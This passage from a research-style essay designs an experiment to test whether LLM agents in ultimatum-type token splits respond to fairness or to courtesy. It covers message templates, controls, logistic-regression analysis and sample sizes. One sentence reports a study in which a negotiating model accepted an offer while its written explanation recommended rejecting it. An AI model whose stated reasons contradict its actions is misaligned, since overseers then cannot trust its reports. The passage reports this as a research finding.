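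This doesn't show that the models confuse courtesy with fairness. Psychologists still dispute whether people have a separate capacity for moral judgement. The models also had nothing to lose in these tests, so the results don't show how much rudeness would affect their decisions if rejecting an offer meant losing something.

### Acting for somebody else

In Binkyte's disaster example, each agent is responsible for a zone whose residents may never see the messages. Suppose there are 100 crates of supplies and each zone needs 50. If Zone 2's agent accepts a 70:30 split because the other agent asked politely, the people in Zone 2 will be 20 crates short. If it rejects a rude 50:50 offer and the negotiation ends, they could lose all 50. In either case, the agent would be giving up supplies that are not its own because of how the other agent spoke to it.

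An agent acting for a client should therefore use the client's standard of fairness. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, it should accept four tokens out of ten for a client with an α of 0.5 and reject them for a client with an α of 4. A client could also tell the agent to walk away from anyone abusive. Without such an instruction, an insult to the agent is a poor reason to give up the client's share, just as rudeness from the other side's lawyer is a poor reason for a lawyer to turn down a good settlement.

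Libert and colleagues propose a rule that supports this. An agent should not choose an option if everyone affected prefers another one and all the relevant authorities permit it. Rejecting a rude 5:5 offer in an ultimatum game breaks this rule if both clients care only about tokens, because each would get nothing instead of five. In that case, rejecting a polite 6:4 offer would break it too. But if B's client would rather have nothing than accept inequality, the rule doesn't require the agent to accept 6:4.

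Tone can still be useful evidence. Contempt might suggest the other agent has ignored Zone 2's needs, and unusual charm might suggest it is hiding something. Either could justify asking for figures before deciding. If the agents will deal with each other again, refusing an abusive offer might also discourage worse treatment later. But that argument depends on what the client stands to gain, and it doesn't apply to a single ultimatum.

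The insult may also be aimed at the people the agent represents. Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, define interactional justice as whether people were treated and represented fairly. They worked with Kiva, a nonprofit microlender that has to decide how to share borrowers' stories with lenders. By their definition, a demeaning story could wrong a borrower who never reads it. Similarly, if Agent A wrote that people in Zone 2 would only waste the supplies, Agent B would have good reason to object on their behalf, though the people there would probably still want their 50 crates.

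## What experiment would tell fairness from politeness?

An experiment to tell fairness from politeness needs many rude fair offers and courteous unfair ones, and the offers must differ only in fairness and politeness. Binkyte's factorial design is a good starting point, but the messages and the instructions to Agent B both need to change.

### What to vary

Suppose Agents A and B have finished a job of ten tasks and have ten tokens to divide as payment. They can save tokens for later jobs, so an extra token is always worth having. Both can read a log that shows who did each task. Agent A sends Agent B a message with the split, and B accepts or rejects it. A researcher could vary five things:

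| Factor | Versions |
|---|---|
| Split, with A's share first | 5:5, 6:4, 7:3 or 8:2 |
| Tone | courteous, neutral or rude |
| Reason | a claim about tasks, an empty reason or no reason |
| Task log | A did as many tasks as it gets tokens, or each agent did five |
| Who decided the split | Agent A or a random draw |

The log lets the experiment test true and false reasons in the same words. At 6:4, A says, "This is because I did six of the ten tasks," which is true if the log shows six tasks for A and false if it shows five. A claims seven tasks at 7:3 and eight at 8:2, so the claim would always justify the split if it were true.

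Under equity, changing the log also changes what B deserves, whether or not A mentions the tasks. The offers without a reason measure this effect. Stating a true reason has its own effect only if, with the same log, B accepts more often when A states the reason than when A gives none.

An empty reason might be "This is because the tokens are divided this way." If it works as well as a true claim, the model is responding to the form of a justification. If a false claim works as well as a true one but an empty reason doesn't, the model is responding to the reason's content but not to whether it matches the log.

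The random draw tests whether B cares who made the decision. A courteous message may suggest that A means well, but A's intentions can't explain a split that A didn't choose. A must still receive its tokens when the draw decides. In many experiments with people, a computer replaces the proposer, so no one but the responder gains or loses from the responder's answer. Radke, Güroğlu and de Bruijn (2012), in *There's Something about a Fair Split*, avoided this by telling participants that a computer sometimes chose for the other player, who would still be paid if the participant accepted.

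Agent A can't give its own reason for a split that a random draw decided, and the two versions of the log are identical at 5:5. Removing these impossible and duplicate combinations leaves 63 in which A decides the split and 21 in which the draw does, or 84 in total.

### Writing the messages

A program should build each message from sentences fixed in advance and insert the numbers. The tone could then depend on a single sentence:

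- courteous: "Thank you for your work on this job, Agent B."
- neutral: "This message concerns the job we finished today, Agent B."
- rude: "I would rather not waste time on you, Agent B."

Each sentence has ten words. The rude one is insulting, but unlike "no debate", it doesn't deny B a say in the split. It also doesn't make a claim about the quality of B's work.

The neutral sentence controls for message length, which might change the answer whatever the tone. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, used this kind of control to test whether emotional stories influence decisions that follow fixed rules. In one case, an applicant wanted to refinance a mortgage but had a credit score of 672, below the required 680. The researchers added either a hardship story or a neutral passage on an unrelated subject, such as a botanical garden, with lengths within 10 percent of each other.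 In a third version, they raised the credit score to 700, which should have changed the decision.

The stories had almost no effect on the eight models, while the models passed 82.2 percent of the tests with changed facts. Without those tests, the models might have seemed unaffected by the stories only because they gave the same answer to everything. An experiment on offers needs a similar check, which it can get by comparing responses to 5:5 and 8:2. The finding about stories may not hold for offers, because Chun and Elkins's models had an explicit rule to apply, whereas Agent B has to decide what is fair.

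Rewriting a message can also change what a model believes about the sender. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models negotiate over five issues, then rewrote one side's messages in an assertive or accommodating style. A program restored the original offers, and the researchers checked that all the numbers still matched. Models that read the assertive version identified that side's top priority 52.5 percent of the time, compared with 47.2 percent for the accommodating version. The offers were identical, so the wording must have affected what the models inferred from them. If courtesy makes Agent B accept more often, the cause may be what B infers about A rather than a preference for courtesy.

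The neutral tone also shows whether courtesy helps or rudeness hurts. Results for neutral messages may not fall between those for the other two tones. In *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025), GPT, Gemini and Llama models answered exam questions posed in three tones. In 27 of 36 comparisons with a very rude prompt, the models were more accurate when the prompt was neutral or very polite. But *Mind Your Tone* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst with neutral prompts, although the differences were small. Since tone can affect accuracy, a model that rejects a rude equal split may have misread the log. The researcher should therefore ask B after each decision how many tokens it was offered and how many tasks it did.

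The researcher needs many sets of messages, each with its own wording for the courteous, neutral and rude versions and for each reason. Models can react strongly to small changes in phrasing that preserve the meaning, according to the research reviewed in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026). If B accepted more offers that began with "Thank you for your work on this job", the cause might be those particular words rather than courtesy in general. Tak and colleagues dealt with this by presenting their ultimatum offers in several equivalent templates, and *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) used handwritten neutral variations of the dictator game.

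Before the experiment, outside raters should check that tone and reasons vary independently. One group could rate how courteous each message is and another how well it justifies the split, so that neither judgement influences the other. The courteous and rude versions of a claim should get about the same rating for justification, and adding a reason should not make a message seem much more polite. The raters should see the log but not B's answer.

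People would be safer raters than language models, at least for borderline messages. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) had four AI judges score 1,200 responses for sycophancy, or excessive agreement and flattery, on a five-point scale. The judges' highest and lowest scores for a response differed by an average of 0.14 points when it showed little or no sycophancy and 1.66 points when it was moderately sycophantic. Researchers should rewrite or leave out messages that raters disagree about.

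### What to tell the responder

Agent B's instructions should state that if B rejects the split, both agents get nothing and A can't make another offer. Otherwise, B might reject the split just to ask for a better message.

Under those rules, a model that maximises its payoff and a model that agrees to everything will both accept 8:2. A few extra trials in which B receives three tokens for rejecting could separate them. The payoff maximiser would then turn down the two tokens, while the agreeable model would still accept them.

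The instructions should not mention tone, justification or fairness, and B should not rate the message until it has decided. To measure the demand effect, the researcher could repeat some offers with Binkyte's instruction to assess clarity and respectful tone, and others with an instruction to assess the size of the shares. If courtesy affects B's decisions only when the instructions mention it, the instructions are producing the effect.

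The rules also need several wordings. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) described the incentives of a bluffing game to two models in three ways: as a story, a formal mechanism and a bare list of payoffs. The description had a larger effect than anything else the researchers varied to test the robustness of their results. They first reported that the models stopped bluffing entirely under the two new descriptions, but the zeros came from an error in their analysis, which they could correct because they had kept the raw answers. They say the corrected figures can at most indicate the direction of the effect, because each condition had only ten games.

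If B explains its decision afterwards, the explanation can't replace the recorded choice. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) reports 11 cases in which a model negotiating with other models accepted an offer but recommended rejecting it in its written explanation.

A harder problem is that a model fills in whatever the prompt leaves out. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, asked GPT-4o mini to act as a shopper and decide whether to buy 40 products at various prices. People bought less as prices rose, but the model's purchases first rose and then fell. When the researchers asked the model to fill in missing details, it inferred from a higher price that the product had also cost more last time and that competing products were more expensive, even though the prices had been chosen at random.

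Agent B could likewise take a low offer as a sign that A did most of the work, and a courteous message as a sign that the two agents will work together again. The log rules out the first assumption, and a statement that they will not meet again rules out the second.

But adding facts to a prompt can make a model give them too much weight. When Gui and Toubia included the price of a competing product, their simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor. Agent B might apply equity only because the prompt includes the log. Repeating some of the offers without the log would show how much it affects Agent B's decisions.

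Gui and Toubia addressed this by telling the model that the price was random and what range it came from. This brought the predictions closer to people's answers with every model they tested. Agent B, however, is not simulating a person, and telling it that a researcher assigned the tone at random would remove any reason to treat courtesy as evidence about A. That would spoil the main experiment but would be useful as an extra condition. If courtesy still increased acceptance there, B's beliefs about A's intentions would be an unlikely explanation.

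### Disguising the ultimatum game

A model that recognises the ultimatum game may repeat text about the game from its training data. According to *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), the solutions to well-known games appear thousands of times in training data, so correct answers don't show that a model can work out the solutions itself. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) goes further and argues that models answer such games by retrieving and recombining textbook material.

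Presenting the split as payment for a finished job partly disguises the ultimatum game. The prompt should also avoid words such as "game", "proposer" and "responder", and the total should change from trial to trial. If it were 730 tokens, a 6:4 split would give A 438 and B 292. *Equilibrium Residuals* similarly drew new payoffs for every training step so that a model could not memorise the answers.

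A disguise can fail, however. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), models played tic-tac-toe and Nim, a game of removing objects from piles, under reworded rules. They often named the original game in their reasoning and performed about as well as before. The researcher should therefore search B's reasoning for references to the ultimatum game. Some models may have recognised the original game without naming it, so the researcher should also show the prompt to the model playing B in a new conversation and ask whether it resembles a known experiment.

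A version that openly names the ultimatum game, with the same log and messages, would also help. If the disguise worked and courtesy has the same effect in both versions, recall of the game is unlikely to explain it.

### Changing the alternatives

The draw removes A's choice. A follow-up experiment could keep the offer at 8:2 and vary the alternative available to A, as Falk and colleagues did with people. Agent B would see both options, such as 8:2 and 5:5, and the message would be the same in every case. If B responds only to the final shares or only to the wording, its decision should not depend on the option A didn't choose.

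A responder that takes the alternative into account may be judging A's intentions, or it may be disappointed to get two tokens when it could have had five. Radke and colleagues separated these explanations with 50 participants. When the alternative was 5:5, participants rejected an 8:2 split 52.0 percent of the time if they thought the proposer had chosen it and 42.5 percent if they thought the computer had. When both options were 8:2, they rejected it only 22.3 percent of the time on average. The alternative therefore raised the rejection rate by about 20 points even when participants thought the proposer had no control, and believing the proposer had chosen the split added roughly ten more.

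*Fairness overrides reputation* (Güney and Newell, 2013) found a larger role for intentions. Having 5:5 as the alternative, instead of another 8:2, raised rejections by 46 points when proposers controlled the choice and by 15 when they did not. Those figures come from separate groups of about 50 students, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain. But the two studies show that the follow-up has to vary both the alternatives and whether A or a random draw picks between them.

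Adding courtesy to this experiment would test for suspicion, which should be strongest when A makes a courteous 8:2 offer after passing up 5:5.

### How many points courtesy is worth

Once the decisions are in, a logistic regression can estimate each effect separately. In its simplest form, it is

logit P(accept) = a + b·share + c·courtesy + v·true reason + e·empty reason

P(accept) is the probability that B accepts, and its logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(P/(1 − P)). A logit of zero means a 50 percent chance, and higher values mean a higher chance. "Share" is the percentage of tokens that B gets. The other variables are 1 if the message has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, so the baseline is a neutral message without a reason. Rudeness, false reasons, the log and the random draw each get a term in the same way.

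The coefficient b is the effect of one more percentage point for B, and c is the effect of courtesy. Dividing c by b gives the number of percentage points that would increase acceptance as much as courtesy does. If A were courteous, it could offer that much less without lowering its chance of acceptance.

Here is an invented example. Let a be −6, b 0.15 per percentage point and c 0.6. For a neutral offer of 40 percent without a reason,

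logit P = −6 + 0.15 × 40 = 0

so B accepts half of the time. Courtesy raises the logit to 0.6, which is a probability of about 65 percent. A neutral offer of 44 percent has the same logit, because −6 + 0.15 × 44 is also 0.6. Courtesy is therefore worth 0.6/0.15, or 4 percentage points.

| B's share | Accepts neutral offer | Accepts courteous offer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 8% |
| 30% | 18% | 29% |
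| 40% | 50% | 65% |
| 50% | 82% | 89% |

In this example, courtesy has the same effect on B as 4 more points of share at every split, but it raises acceptance by 15 points at 40 percent and only 7 at 50 percent. The gain is smaller at 50 percent because B already accepts most offers there, leaving less room for an increase. A researcher who compared the raw percentages might wrongly conclude that courtesy affects B more when the split is unequal.

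The coefficients for reasons convert to percentage points of the offer in the same way. If v were 0.9 and e were 0.3, a true reason would be worth 6 points and an empty one 2. A negative c would mean that courtesy makes acceptance less likely. If c were −0.6, a courteous proposer would have to offer 44 percent to be accepted as often as a neutral one that offered 40.

The conversion doesn't work if B hardly responds to the share. GPT-5 mini's stated minimum was close to zero, so it might accept every split in the experiment. Then b would be close to zero, and c/b could be very large or meaningless. A short pilot should find the shares that each model accepts about half the time, because tone can't have much effect on an offer that a model always accepts or always rejects.

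### When courtesy depends on something else

The simple model assumes that courtesy has the same effect on the logit whatever else is in the offer. But in Binkyte's experiment, GPT-4 accepted 6:4 only when the message was both courteous and clearly reasoned. An interaction term allows for this:

logit P(accept) = a + b·share + c·courtesy + v·true reason + i·(courtesy × true reason)

The last term counts only when both features are present. Suppose c is 0, v is 0.9 and i is 0.6. At a share of 40 percent, B accepts half of the offers that come without a reason, and courtesy doesn't change that. When the offer includes a true reason, courtesy raises acceptance from 71 to 82 percent. A regression without the interaction would estimate a moderate effect of courtesy on every offer, which would be too large for offers without a reason and too small for offers with a true one.

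Three other interactions help tell the explanations apart. Courtesy and share should interact if courtesy makes B suspicious of low offers but not of equal ones. If B treats courtesy as a sign of good intentions, courtesy should have a smaller effect when a random draw decides the split. The share and the log should interact if B applies equity, but not if it applies equality.

### How many trials it would take

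Suppose B accepts 50 percent of neutral offers and 60 percent of courteous ones. The number of independent trials needed for each tone is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. With these rates,

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 385

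Detecting the larger difference in the invented example, from 50 to about 65 percent, would take about 177 trials per tone. Binkyte ran each condition five times.

Detecting an interaction between courtesy and giving a reason takes many more trials. If the effect of courtesy differs by 10 points depending on whether a reason is given, the researcher would need about 770 trials in each of the four combinations to detect that difference. The total of 3,080 is four times the total for a simple comparison of two tones.

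These figures assume that the trials are independent. If a model is given one courteous message 385 times, its 385 answers are evidence about only that message. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that treating repeated answers like answers from different people makes the results look more precise than they are. At a temperature of zero, where a model always picks the most probable next word, repeating a question adds almost no information. For this reason, Han and colleagues measured uncertainty across their different pirate questions and participants instead of repeating each question.

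The usual correction, which *GYROval* (2026) recommends for tests of language models, is to divide the number of answers by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of answers per message and ρ (rho) measures how similar answers to the same message are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. For example, *The Granularity Gap* had 8,830 responses to about 350 prompts, with a ρ of 0.171. The design effect was 5.15, so the responses were equivalent to only about 1,716 independent ones.

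If ρ were also 0.171 for Agent B, showing B the same message any number of times would give no more information than about six independent trials (1/0.171). Matching 385 independent trials would take at least 66 different messages in each tone.

A workable experiment might use 120 sets of messages. When A decides on 6:4, each set provides six offers in each tone, one for each combination of three kinds of reason and two logs, making 720 decisions per tone. With a design effect of 1 + 0.171 × 5, or 1.855, these are equivalent to about 388 independent trials. This estimate is probably cautious, since the courteous and neutral messages in a set share most of their wording, and comparing them within the set removes some of the variation. Running every set through all 84 combinations would take 10,080 decisions per model.

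Showing that courtesy has no effect is harder than detecting an effect, because a small experiment can easily miss a real difference. Chun and Elkins decided in advance that a shift of less than 3 percentage points would be too small to matter. In an additional test with immigration cases, they found a statistically detectable shift of 0.8 points, which was below that threshold. If B accepts about half of all offers, ruling out a 3-point effect takes more than 2,100 independent trials per tone, even if the observed difference is exactly zero.

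The researcher should also decide beforehand which comparisons are primary. With 84 combinations and several wordings of the rules, some differences will look significant by chance. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends registering such a plan before collecting data. The main comparison could be between courteous and neutral offers at 6:4, followed by the interactions, with everything else treated as exploratory.

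More messages make the result more reliable for one model, but they don't show that it holds for language models in general. For a general claim, each model counts as one data point, and *GYROval* calculates that tests on 11 to 20 models give false positives 8 to 12 percent of the time instead of the intended 5 percent.

A further experiment could let Agent A write its own messages again. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) proposes a way to measure what this changes. It compares how much a change in presentation affects a model's cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma when the model plays against fixed strategies and when it plays against another model. If the effect is larger against another model, the interaction has amplified it. Courtesy could likewise affect B more or less when A can respond to B's behaviour.

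### Which results would support which explanation

| Result | Best-supported explanation |
|---|---|
| B accepts every split, but rejects two tokens when rejecting pays three | payoff maximisation |
| B accepts every split, even when rejecting pays more | general tendency to agree |
| Acceptance falls with B's share whatever the log shows, and tone and reasons have no effect | a standard of equality, or a trade-off between equality and money |
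| Acceptance depends on whether the log justifies the split, even when A gives no reason | a standard of equity |
| True claims increase acceptance, but false and empty ones don't | response to sound reasons |
| True and false claims work equally well, but empty ones don't | response to plausible reasons without checking them |
| True, false and empty reasons all work equally well | response to the form of a justification |
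| Courtesy increases acceptance equally at every share, even when B knows the tone is random | response to polite wording |
| Courtesy increases acceptance only when A chose the split | courtesy taken as a sign of good intentions |
| Courtesy reduces acceptance of low offers but not equal ones, most of all when A passed up 5:5 | suspicion that A is using courtesy to get away with an unfair offer |
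| Courtesy reduces acceptance at every share | general distrust or dislike of courteous messages |
| B rejects rude equal splits but treats neutral and courteous ones alike | objection to disrespect |
| Tone matters only when the instructions mention it | demand effect |
| An effect appears only when the prompt names the ultimatum game | recall of published experiments |

"Equally" in this table refers to effects on the logit, not to percentage points. A model could fit several rows, for example by applying equity to the split and rejecting insults. In that case, c/b would measure how much of its share the model gives up for more polite treatment.

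Acceptance rates can't settle whether an agent that rejects equal splits offered rudely is defending fairness or only manners, because the answer depends on whether respect is part of fairness.

They also can't rule out that a model only imitates fair decisions, a possibility Libert and colleagues discuss. New jobs, totals and wordings make imitation less likely to succeed, but if it succeeded everywhere, researchers would have to look inside the model to distinguish it from fairness.

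A 50 percent acceptance rate is also ambiguous because B might switch between standards of fairness. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes the possibility that a model answers from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of one stable position. If B applied equity in half of its runs and equality in the other half, it would accept half of the 6:4 offers when A did six tasks. A model with one standard that found the offer borderline would do the same. Acceptance rates at other splits could help distinguish these explanations, but two standards applied with varying strictness could produce almost any pattern that one uncertain standard could.
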